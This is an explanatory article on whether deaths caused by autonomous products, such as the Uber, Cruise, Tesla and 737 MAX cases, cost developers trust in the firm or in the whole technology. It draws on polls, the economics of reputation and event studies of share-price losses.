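# How a developer's safety failures shape acceptance of its autonomous products

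## Trust in a firm and trust in a technology

Autonomous products are machines that carry out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and airliners have long had systems that adjust the controls on their own. When one of these machines kills someone, people who hear of it may conclude that its maker was careless, that machines of its kind are dangerous, or that some accidents are to be expected. They may then avoid that developer's products, all products of that kind, or neither. Their response matters for safety as well as business, because a developer that expects to lose customers after a death has a reason to prevent one.

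Much of the evidence comes from four cases. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a San Francisco pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and California suspended Cruise's permit. In August 2021, the US road-safety regulator began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

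### The basic terms

*Firm-level trust* is willingness to rely on a product because of who made it. A passenger who rides with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, but would have refused a Cruise car shows this kind of trust. *Technology-level trust* is willingness to rely on a kind of product regardless of who made it, so someone who would ride in any company's robotaxi has a lot of it. A person can hold quite different views at the two levels. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, described Texans who support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that deploy them.

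*Acceptance* means what people do or allow, such as buying an autonomous vehicle, riding in one, sharing the road with one, or permitting it to operate. A city that allows robotaxis on its streets accepts them in this sense, regardless of what its residents say in polls.

A *reputational penalty* is the business a firm loses after a failure because others trust it less. For example, an airline imposes one when it cancels an aircraft order because it trusts the manufacturer less. The term excludes fines, damages paid to a victim's family and the cost of repairing the fault, because the firm would face these even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

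The people who can impose such a penalty are the firm's *counterparties*, the customers, suppliers, employees, lenders and investors who deal with it by choice. A *third party* is someone the product can harm who has no dealings with the firm, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. In surveys, people answer much the same way about either role. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,112 American citizens, 61% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car and 62% as a pedestrian near one. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) summarises a larger survey of 8,567 adults, in which about 25% were comfortable riding alone in a driverless car and 22% were comfortable walking or cycling near one.

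A passenger who is uneasy about a robotaxi can call another taxi, but a pedestrian still has to share the street with it. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* pointed out in its account of the Cruise affair that companies test and deploy robotaxis in cities without residents' explicit consent. A pedestrian's objections therefore reach the company mainly through politics and regulation. There is some support for this, as 74% of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

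### Who is driving

Driver assistance and driverless operation look similar to a bystander but divide responsibility differently. With *driver assistance*, the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise; Autopilot is the best-known example. In *driverless* operation, such as that of a Waymo robotaxi, no human is responsible for watching the road.

The usual technical vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts features into levels from 0 to 5. Features at levels 0 to 2 support the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, explains that people using these features are still driving, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. From level 3 upward, the person in the driver's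 seat is not driving while the feature is on, although a level 3 car may ask them to take over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a plainer test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

The automation levels describe features, and one car may have several. After a crash, it matters which feature was on at the time, and the car's make and model do not show this.

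The level of automation affects whom people hold responsible. When a driverless taxi hits someone, the company that built and runs it is the obvious one to blame, though another road user may share the fault. If the car was on driver assistance, its manufacturer can blame the driver, who was supposed to be watching. The same software mistake might therefore damage trust in the maker of a driver-assistance system less than trust in a robotaxi company. Uber's test car fell between the two, since the company was developing it to drive itself but had put an operator behind the wheel to monitor it. SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles, but airliners raise a similar question because their pilots are at the controls when the automation goes wrong.

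Many people do not distinguish between driver assistance and full automation the way engineers do. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 22% of Americans expect systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. People who believe that will probably blame the manufacturer for a crash that the manufacturer blames on the driver. They may also take a driver-assistance crash as evidence about robotaxis. The SAE levels of automation do not determine who must pay for a crash. *Automated driving*, an older summary of the SAE scheme, calls them "technical rather than legal". In YouGov's May poll, 40% of respondents picked confusion over liability after an accident as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

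### Why stated trust and actual use part ways

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Seven months later Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in a single month, a state record and 50% more than in September 2025, according to figures from the state's utilities regulator (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

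The two numbers are compatible, mostly because they describe different people. Pew found that 5% of adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, and Batur and Pendyala found 7%. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had taken a ride, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely to have done so as people with some college or an associate degree. A robotaxi company can grow by half among people like these riders without any change in opinion across the rest of the country.

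Most of the others have never had the chance to refuse a ride. In YouGov's poll, 59% said there were no driverless taxis in their city or town, and another 22% were not sure. Only 16% knew of a local service and had not tried it.

People also choose a taxi for reasons other than crash risk. *Rise of the Machines* (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents that covered accidents and harassment in separate questions. Only 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, though not statistically different from the 12% for Uber and Lyft. More respondents rated autonomous vehicles safe from harassment and crime (23%) than said the same of ride-hailing with a driver (17%), and women accounted for almost all of that gap. A woman who thinks a robotaxi is slightly more likely to crash, but much less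 likely to leave her alone with a threatening stranger, may reasonably choose the robotaxi, yet a pollster who asked her only about crashes would record her as distrustful.

Trust also depends on what the vehicle is used for. J.D. Power, a market-research company, found in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food and 31% for transporting children. People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with the idea of riding in one. In Pew's survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. An uneventful trip may explain part of that difference, but part must come from comfortable people being more likely to ride in the first place. A single survey cannot separate the two effects.

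Changing the wording of a survey question can shift the results more than a real change in opinion would. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of US drivers in AAA's 2025 survey would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 36% of respondents had already ridden in a driverless car or said they definitely or probably would, given the opportunity. The gap between these results doesn't show a surge in trust, because the surveys asked different questions. Pollsters can detect the effect of a fatal crash only by asking the same question before and after it.

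Another limitation is that nearly all these questions ask about "a driverless car" without naming a company. They measure trust in the technology and provide almost no evidence about trust in particular firms. Brand tracking comes closer to measuring trust in a firm. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that during 2026 Americans' general impression of Waymo declined while their consideration of it (roughly, whether they would think of using it) rose.

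Ride counts are also an imperfect measure of trust, because they can fall when a firm limits its service. Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, some 9% below June. Hubbard connects the dip with the company's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, so it need not mean that riders trusted Waymo less. A reputational penalty includes only the part of a fall that comes from lost trust. That part is harder to isolate after a serious failure, because a firm often withdraws vehicles, or a regulator orders it to, just when customers might be turning away.

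Regulators can also approve driverless services when public opinion is unfavorable. In May, 51% of YouGov's respondents opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 31% supported it. In August, California's utilities regulator approved a larger service area for Waymo. Hubbard reports that the area covers 18 counties and that Sacramento and San Diego are among the new ones.

### What each answer predicts

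Suppose two robotaxi companies, A and B, share a market of 100 rides, and one of A's cars kills someone. The invented figures below show what an observer would look for.

| What people do after the death | A's rides | B's rides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the death) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Avoid A, switch to B | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Avoid A, return to human drivers | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Avoid all driverless taxis | 30 | 45 | 75 |
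| Avoid neither | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If trust attaches to the firm, B keeps its customers or gains some of A's. If it attaches to the technology, B loses customers although it has done nothing wrong. If people avoid neither the firm nor the technology, demand does not change. A drops to 30 in both of the first two cases, so a study can only tell them apart by also following B.

B's ride figures can also be misleading. Suppose fear makes each company lose a tenth of its rides, so A falls from 40 to 36 and B from 60 to 54. Customers then move six of A's remaining rides to B, leaving A with 30 and B with 60. The totals would be the same if people had distrusted only A and replaced ten of its rides with human-driven ones. Steady sales at B could therefore mean that people don't distrust it, or that it lost some customers to fear and gained as many from A. Researchers need evidence of what people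 think of B, from experiments or from surveys that name companies, to tell these cases apart.

Waymo is the only autonomous ride-hailing service in Los Angeles County, so a resident who stops using Waymo also stops using driverless taxis there, whatever the reason. Early markets for new technology often have only one provider, which makes it much harder to measure trust in the firm separately from trust in the technology.

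A developer's reason to be careful depends on whether people place their trust in the firm or in the technology. If they trust or distrust each firm separately, a developer loses business because of its own safety record, and safer competitors gain. Spending money to prevent deaths then protects the developer's own business, at least where customers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Economic theories of reputation address how far the threat of losing business can discipline a firm.

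Trust in the technology as a whole weakens the link between a company's safety record and public acceptance of its products. In the invented market, A's failure loses A ten rides and B fifteen, and A has no commercial reason to count B's fifteen when it sets its safety budget. A can also lose a quarter of its rides through B's mistake, however careful A has been. Each company is therefore tempted to spend less on safety and rely on the others' caution. The same exposure also gives careful companies a motive to press for common rules or to distance themselves from whoever has just failed. Axios reported that after the Cruise crash, other developers generally dismissed Cruise's troubles as self-inflicted, the result of expanding before the technology was ready. They may well have been right, but rivals would want the public to believe this whether or not it was true, so their comments are poor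 evidence of what the public did believe.

If people avoid neither the firm nor the technology after a death, the threat of lost business gives the developer no reason to be careful. Staying with the product can be sensible, because a product that has killed someone may still be safer than whatever customers would use instead. They may also stay because they never heard of the death, because they blame the human who was supposed to be watching, or because the person who died was a pedestrian and they are passengers. The pressure to prevent another death then has to come from courts, regulators and the developer's own staff.

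## How the threat of lost business can make a firm careful

The more profit a developer makes from its customers, the more strongly the threat of losing them pushes it to prevent deaths. A firm that makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave. In the early 1980s economists worked out how much profit a firm must be making to gain more from keeping its promises about quality than from breaking them.

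### The profit from being trusted

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises. Customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it, but news of a bad purchase reaches every other customer immediately. A firm can charge for a good product and supply a poor one, but only once, because afterwards no customer will believe its promises.

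In slightly simplified notation, the firm keeps its promise if

H / r > C / (1 + r)

H is the profit the firm makes in each period by supplying what it promised, C is the profit from a single period of cheating, and r is the interest rate per period. The left side is today's value of receiving H every period forever. The right side is today's value of receiving C once, at the end of the first period. At an interest rate of 5%, honesty is more profitable as long as C is less than 21 times H.

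In a fully competitive market, rivals push prices down until they only just cover costs. A firm then has no future profit to lose, so cheating is always more profitable, even though the whole market will find out. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check for themselves, so nobody supplies anything better. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers who want quality have to pay more than it costs to produce, and compared the extra to "protection money".

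New firms attracted by this extra profit can't compete it away by cutting prices, because customers would take a low price to mean that the firm has too little to lose. They compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if the firm loses its good name, such as advertising and expensive signs. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Specialised equipment that nobody else would buy has a similar effect.

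Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, gave the idea a simpler form. In the working paper behind it, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), each firm sells one item per period, and its reputation is the quality of the last item it sold. The firm maintains quality if

((1 + r) / r) × [p(q) − c(q)] ≥ p(q) − c(q₀)

The price of an item that buyers believe to be of quality q is p(q), and c(q) is the cost of making it. The cheapest quality anyone may sell is q₀, which costs c(q₀). The left side is therefore the value of earning the honest margin now and in every later period, and the right side is the profit from selling one minimum-quality item at the high price. Rearranging gives the lowest price at which honesty pays:

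p(q) ≥ c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

The last term is the premium. It equals the interest on the money a firm could save by cutting corners.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful product costs $100 to make, a minimum-quality one costs $80, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The firm has to charge $102 for the careful product. At that price, cheating by selling the minimum-quality product instead would earn $22 once, which is also what a $2 margin every period forever is worth today. The premium is this small only because buyers discover the cheating after one period. Shapiro's formulas also cover slower discovery.

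| How buyers learn the true quality | Premium needed on a $100 product |
|---|---|
| Always, after one period | $2.00 |
| Always, after five periods | $12.21 |
| With a 5% chance in each period | $40.00 |
| With a 5% chance in each period, where the legal minimum costs $90 | $20.00 |

Safety belongs in the lower rows. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. A car with weak brakes stops normally on almost every trip, so its owner may never learn that the manufacturer saved money on the brakes. If competition holds the price below $140, the firm in the third row does better by lowering quality.

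The fourth row shows how regulation can support reputation. A higher legal minimum standard reduces what a firm can save by cheating, and so reduces the premium needed to keep it honest. The standard also hurts buyers who would have preferred the cheaper product it bans. Shapiro (1982) had already argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

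### How much safety an airline will buy

Few airlines set out to sell a dangerous flight at the price of a safe one. The more usual decision is how much to spend on making an unlikely event less likely still. The economist Ian Savage modelled that decision. In Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the expected safety cost of a flight is

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

S, the level of safety, is the probability that the flight does not crash. The first term, e(S), is what the airline spends on prevention, including better pilots, more training and proper maintenance. It rises faster and faster as S approaches 1, because the airline makes the cheapest improvements first. The second term is the chance of a crash, 1 − S, multiplied by D, the cost of a crash to the airline.

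D includes the wrecked aircraft, compensation and higher insurance premiums. It also includes the reputational penalty, which is the revenue the airline loses if passengers avoid it and the extra cost of raising capital. The suffering of the passengers and their families counts towards D only to the extent that the airline must legally pay for it or loses other customers because of it.

Total cost is lowest where e′(S), the rate at which prevention costs rise as safety improves, equals D, the cost of a crash. Suppose a crash would cost the airline $1bn. A measure that cuts the chance of a crash by one in a million per flight then saves an average of $1,000 per flight, and is worth buying if it costs less than that. An airline that stops before e′(S) reaches D could lower its total costs by buying more safety. A larger reputational penalty raises D, and so raises the level of safety at which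 total cost is lowest.

Beyond the minimum-cost point, each safety improvement costs the airline more than it saves, so the airline will make it only if passengers pay higher fares for it. In theory they might, because some people are more cautious than others. Savage shows that if passengers could see how safe each airline was, one airline could sell very safe flights at a high fare while another sold slightly less safe flights at a lower fare. Both would make more money than if they offered identical flights and competed on price.

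Savage reports that mainstream airlines of the same type and region generally have statistically indistinguishable safety records and rarely mention safety in their advertising. His main explanation is that passengers cannot observe the chance of a crash. Crashes are too rare to be used to rank ordinary airlines, and passengers generally have no access to information about training and maintenance. Even professionals struggle to say how much a given amount of training improves safety. Because passengers can compare fares but not safety, a safer airline cannot recover its extra spending. Advertising its crash rate might not help either, because that would remind people that aircraft crash.

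If passengers could tell nothing about safety, every airline would eventually let its safety fall to the level that minimises its costs. Savage doubts that this happens, and suggests that passengers can at least recognise and avoid a "notorious" airline. Minimum safety standards could also keep airlines above that level, so aviation's good safety record is weak evidence that reputation keeps airlines safe.

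### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a firm's products have a 5% chance each year of causing a serious failure, which would cost the firm $2bn in lost business. A safety programme costing $40m a year would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the firm's expected yearly loss from $100m to $20m. This $80m saving is twice what the programme costs, so the firm pays for it.

Suppose that investigators trace only 60% of failures to their cause, and that the firm loses no business over the others. The expected saving falls to $48m, which still covers the cost. Suppose also that customers have trouble telling firms apart, so that only 60% of the loss falls on the firm at fault and its rivals bear the rest. The saving falls to $28.8m, which no longer covers the cost. The firm drops the programme, even though it would have prevented just as many failures as before, and the chance of a failure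 goes back up to 5%.

With only one of these problems, the programme would still have been worth buying. It costs half of the $80m saving, so the firm stops paying for it when it expects to bear less than half of the $2bn. The shortfall is $11.2m a year. Because the programme lowers the chance of a failure by four percentage points, legal fines and damages averaging $280m per failure would bring the firm back to break-even.

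The example also assumes that the firm has $2bn to lose. A start-up worth $500m can't lose more than $500m, however bad the failure. The programme could save it at most 4% of that, or $20m a year, so it would not pay $40m for the programme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the things that distort how careful a firm chooses to be, because a firm can ignore any harm it causes beyond what its assets can cover.

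Firms that expect to close have even less reason to be careful. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no premium is high enough to keep the firm honest on that sale, since no later business depends on it. Buyers will then pay only for minimum quality in the last period, so the firm has no future premium to protect in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Premiums can still work if customers know that the firm will close some day but not when.

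An airline close to bankruptcy can save on maintenance now and leave its creditors to deal with a later crash. Savage reviews several studies that looked for this effect. Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and estimated that a drop in financial performance from average to one standard deviation below raised an airline's accident rate by 7.5%. The link held only for the small and middle-sized airlines in her sample. By contrast, a study of 120 Canadian airlines found that higher operating margins went with more accidents among smaller carriers, although carriers whose debts exceeded their assets did have worse records. Savage adds that crashes can cause poor finances as well as result from them, so the evidence that struggling airlines cut corners is suggestive at best.

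Klein and Leffler's argument also implies that fierce competition can make firms less careful, because it removes the profit they would lose if customers stopped trusting them. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, studied American airline accidents from 1995 to 2018 and found that passengers' injuries were worse when competition in the industry was stronger. Sleiman's explanation is that airlines spend part of their extra profits on safety. Klein and Leffler's is slightly different: firms are careful because they are afraid of losing those profits. The result fits both explanations, but it covers only how badly people were hurt in accidents, which is one part of safety.

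### When firms share a reputation

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made the product that let them down. Buyers who don't know can judge the firms only as a group. Economists say such firms have a *collective reputation*, which they share because outsiders cannot tell them apart well.

For example, a shopper may know that an apple comes from Washington State but not who grew it. A grower who ships poor apples keeps all the savings, but every grower in the state shares the damage to the name. Each is therefore tempted to free-ride, or benefit from the others' good work without contributing to it. In *Collective Reputation and Quality*, Winfree and McCluskey show that when buyers cannot trace a product to its maker, each firm has an incentive to choose lower quality than would be best for the group. They compare the shared name to a common pasture that each herder is tempted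 to overgraze, and see the result as support for minimum quality standards.

When one firm's failure hurts a whole industry, that firm's incentive to be careful weakens if its rivals' losses replace part of its own loss, but not if they come on top of it.

In the earlier example, the failure costs $2bn and every failure is traced. If the $2bn is a fixed total and rivals bear $800m of it, the firm at fault loses only $1.2bn. Its expected saving from the programme falls from $80m to $48m, which weakens its incentive to be careful. If the firm still loses the full $2bn and its rivals lose another $800m, its expected saving stays at $80m and its incentive is unchanged. But the firm ignores the $32m a year that the programme would save its rivals, so it would turn down a programme costing $100m even though the industry as a whole would save $112m.

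The hypothetical robotaxi market described earlier was of the second kind, because company A lost ten rides after killing someone whether or not company B also lost customers. Real cases are harder to classify. Savage cites a study of Taiwanese crashes in which demand for the other airlines also temporarily fell by 5%, but that isn't enough to tell how much the airline that crashed would have lost if passengers had blamed it alone.

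Even the second kind of spillover can indirectly weaken a firm's incentive to be careful if rivals fail often. A firm that expects a rival's accident to ruin its market within a few years has less future profit to protect, which makes a quick gain more attractive under Klein and Leffler's inequality.

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), the French economist Jean Tirole explains how a group's bad reputation can last. He defines a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. Outsiders know this average and have some information about each member, but not all of it. The group's reputation would be irrelevant if they knew everything about each member, but no member would gain by behaving well if outsiders had no individual information.

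Tirole's main example is corruption. In his model, some people never cheat, some always do, and opportunists cheat when they gain by it. Employers give the better jobs to people they trust. The same population can settle into either of two patterns. If most people behave honestly, employers trust anyone with a clean record, so opportunists keep their records clean. If cheating is common, a clean record may only mean that the person hasn't been caught yet. Honesty then brings no reward, so opportunists cheat and the employers' suspicion is justified.

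One bad episode can move a group from the first pattern to the second. Suppose that for one period cheating is so profitable that everyone does it. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but employers can't tell them from the people who cheated. If the suspicion will last long enough, the newcomers do better by cheating too, and so does the generation after them. The group may stay corrupt after everyone involved in the original episode has gone. A one-period crackdown may have no lasting effect, because suspicion takes longer than one period to fade.

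Tirole wrote about individuals in a group, including workers in a firm, so the argument needs some adjustment for firms in an industry. A firm can protect its reputation by dismissing careless workers, but robotaxi companies cannot expel a careless competitor. A regulator can do something similar by suspending that competitor's permit. The argument about newcomers applies most easily to an industry. A careful developer entering a distrusted industry receives little trust at first and so has little to lose by becoming careless. Trout sees a related problem among developers of advanced AI, where one company's disaster could damage the reputation of all.

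### Conditions for the threat to work

The threat of lost business makes a firm more careful to the extent that the following conditions hold.

- Failures are visible. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but as Savage notes, figures on events such as engines shut down in flight are hard to obtain and interpret. A firm can have many near misses without losing a customer.
- People attribute failures correctly. Savage observes that crashes often follow such odd chains of events that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. Blaming an innocent firm does harm as well, because a firm that will lose the same business whether or not it was careful gains nothing from care.
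- Punishment comes soon. A careless airline may go several years without a visible rise in crashes. In the worked example, a ten-year wait for the loss, at 10% interest, would reduce the $80m saving to about $31m, which is too little to justify the programme.
- Customers can switch. Some air routes have only one airline, and a passenger who distrusts it has to travel another way or stay at home.
- The firm expects to survive under its own name. Klein and Leffler simply assume that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same industry under a new one. A firm that expects the government to rescue it also has less to fear.
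- The victims are people whose custom the firm needs, or people those customers care about.

A firm may lose less business when its product harms people who aren't its customers, which matters most for machines that operate in public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered third parties, such as pedestrians and other drivers, as well as the people in the cars. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties unless liability or regulation makes them pay for it. They add that people in companies also care about not hurting anyone, so a calculation based on profit alone is closer to a worst case than to a prediction. A robotaxi company that hits a pedestrian will lose business only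 if its passengers object to the collision or take it as a sign that they could be hurt themselves.

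## How much firms lose after a safety failure, and whose injury counts

Researchers can rarely count the customers a firm loses after a failure, so most estimate the loss from its share price. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they fall when investors think customers will leave, long before sales figures come out. The best-known finding is that a firm loses business when it harms its own customers or investors, but little or none when it harms strangers. If that holds for autonomous vehicles, the market protects passengers much better than pedestrians.

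### How an event study works

An *event study* estimates how much a piece of news changed a firm's value. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used a standard five-step version to study penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and 2011.

1. Find the day on which investors first heard the news.
2. Take the 260 trading days that end two days before the announcement, and estimate how the firm's shares normally move with the market.
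3. Calculate the *abnormal return* for each day around the news, which is the part of the share-price change that general market movements do not explain.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window. Armour and colleagues used three days, starting the day before the announcement in case the news leaked.
5. Average the result over many firms, and test whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

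The formula for the third step is

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the firm's return on that day and Rₘ is the market's. The number β measures how strongly the firm's shares follow the market, and α is their usual daily change when the market is flat.

Suppose a firm has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day its product kills someone, the market falls 1% and the firm's shares fall 5%. The shares would normally have fallen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.8%. If the firm was worth $10bn, the news cost its shareholders $380m. Many shares can move 2% on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, so the abnormal return from one failure is weak evidence, and researchers prefer to average over dozens.

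An event study captures only what surprises investors. If they already suspected a problem, part of the loss came before the announcement. American investigations often become public in stages over several years, so it is hard to know which days to count. Armour and colleagues chose Britain because its regulators at the time announced each case only once, after they had set the penalty.

The method also needs a firm with listed shares, preferably one whose main business is the product that failed. Uber had no listed shares in March 2018, and Cruise was a small part of General Motors. If a subsidiary that makes up 2% of its parent's value lost half its worth, the parent's shares might fall by only 1%, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from an ordinary daily price change.

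### Separating lost trust from the bills

The total loss in value includes fines, damages and repairs as well as lost trust. To isolate the reputational penalty, researchers subtract everything else they can measure:

reputational penalty = total loss in value − fines − damages − repair costs

If the firm in the example pays a $100m fine, $80m in damages and $60m to fix the fault, $140m of the $380m is left.

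Jonathan Karpoff, a finance scholar whose survey *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (2012) covers much of this research, uses the photocopier company Xerox as an example. Xerox had overstated its earnings. Cases like this require subtracting one more item, because part of the fall in the share price comes from investors correcting a price they had based on false accounts. They would do so even if they trusted the firm's managers as much as ever.

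Any loss the researcher fails to subtract is counted in the reputational penalty. Suppose investors expect courts to award $200m in damages, but the researcher subtracts the $80m that the courts eventually award. The other $120m is then counted as lost trust, although it came from investors overestimating the damages. Higher insurance premiums and the cost of new rules can inflate the figure in the same way. If a regulator responds to a crash by requiring a year of extra testing, the firm loses a year's revenue even if passengers are still willing to ride.

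The leftover may also include profits that the firm made by behaving badly. A bank that has to stop selling unsuitable products loses that income whether or not its customers forgive it. An airline would similarly lose the savings from skipping maintenance. Armour and colleagues checked for this by comparing wrongs that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, with wrongs that did not, such as carrying out customers' orders late. If lost profits explain the leftover, it should be larger for the profitable wrongs. They found no significant difference, but with only 26 cases they could easily have missed a modest one.

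### Karpoff's pattern

Karpoff's survey compares the leftover loss across several kinds of failure. For air crashes, it relies on Mitchell and Maloney (1989), who found that an airline's shares lost 1.68% in one day when the crash involved pilot error or poor oversight by the airline. Havelaar's thesis, which reviews the crash studies, reports that Chance and Ferris (1987) found a similar average loss of 1.2% on the day of the crash, across 49 crashes, and no significant reaction afterwards. The largest single fall was 11.4%.

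These are small losses for such terrible events. One reason may be that crashes are so rare that a single one is a poor guide to an airline's safety. Rose (1991) points out in *Fear of Flying?* that one more accident in five years can greatly raise a typical airline's accident rate. A new robotaxi company has a much shorter record, so one death might reasonably change an investor's opinion of it more.

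It is also unclear how much of an airline's loss after a crash comes from losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied demand as well as share prices and found that a crash had little or no effect on demand, according to *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009). If passengers kept flying, some of the fall in share prices must reflect other costs, or investors must have expected a drop in demand that didn't happen.

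The survey's evidence on recalls comes from Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who studied American carmakers and drug companies. The direct costs of a recall explained only about 23% of the fall in a firm's value. Lost goodwill is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

Firms lost about 1% of their value when news of an environmental violation came out. Legal penalties and clean-up costs accounted for the whole loss, so researchers could not attribute any of it to lost trust.

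Karpoff argues that the penalty depends on whether the victims are counterparties or third parties. Passengers who learn that an airline was careless have reason to avoid it or to want a lower fare. People who buy a chemical company's products get the same product whether or not the company polluted a river, so they have no selfish reason to leave. They may still care about the river, but not enough to change suppliers. The polluter still loses its 1%, but the money goes to regulators, courts and clean-up contractors. If regulators and courts are weak, the loss could disappear.

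### A cleaner test from Britain

Armour and colleagues tested the distinction on 40 cases. They began with 341 announcements and dropped those about individuals or unlisted companies, those that had leaked, and those that coincided with other news. In 26 of the remaining cases, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling mortgage products or giving the stock market important news too late. In the other 14, the firm had wronged third parties by breaking money-laundering rules, misreporting its trades or manipulating a market.

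| Average change, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Part due to fines | −0.13% | −0.19% |
| Part due to compensation | −0.18% | 0.00% |
| Left over | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Firms that harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, relative to their value, but their shares did not fall. Over all 40 cases, the loss in firm value beyond the fine and compensation was 1.41%, roughly nine times the average fine, or five times the average fine and compensation combined. Larger payments did not predict a larger additional loss, so investors do not seem to have used the fine to judge how badly the firm had behaved.

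There is good evidence that firms lose more after harming customers or investors than after harming third parties, since the difference passed two kinds of statistical test. The evidence that harming third parties costs a firm nothing is weaker. With only 14 cases, a true average loss of 1% would also fit the data. The result for customers and investors also depends on leaving out cases with leaks or confusing news. When Armour and colleagues put 40 such cases back, the average fall in that group shrank from 2.62% to 1.32%, and it was significantly different from zero on only one of the two tests.

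Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) examined a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier studies had. Armour and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that many of those lawsuits concerned less serious behaviour.

The larger problem with applying the British third-party cases to autonomous products is that nobody died in them. Customers can ignore a bank's faulty transaction reports, most of which would never make the news, much more easily than a pedestrian's death. The environmental cases are more comparable, but they also seldom involve both an identifiable victim and a video of the event.

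### Recalls without a penalty

Karpoff's account implies that recalls should be costly, because a defective car endangers the person who bought it. Freedman and colleagues list six older studies of how share prices responded to recalls, and in five of them the recalling firms suffered statistically significant losses.

The exception is Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), which directly challenges Jarrell and Peltzman. The car part of Jarrell and Peltzman's study used 63 major recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the same period and removed recalls that overlapped. When two recalls fall close together, a researcher can't tell which one moved the price and may count the same fall twice. Guo (2023), in *Impact of Product Recalls on Stock Price*, reports that only one of the remaining recalls significantly affected the carmaker's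 shares. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) also found that the market's reaction to car recalls was too small to deter anyone.

More recent studies of car recalls have found similar results. Guo studied 1,165 American recalls by ten carmakers between 2000 and 2021 and found that shares fell slightly over seven days, but the fall was not statistically significant. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no significant effect in 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, whether the economy was growing or in recession. However, Guo also cites work on recalls between 2005 and 2012 that found a significant fall on the day of the announcement.

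Recalls have become routine, which probably explains much of this. The American car industry averaged 547 recalls a year in 2001–2010 and 775 a year in the following decade. The ten carmakers in Guo's sample each averaged about five a year, so investors already expect some recalls, and share prices reflect that. A carmaker could therefore lose customers over its recalls year after year without any single announcement moving its share price.

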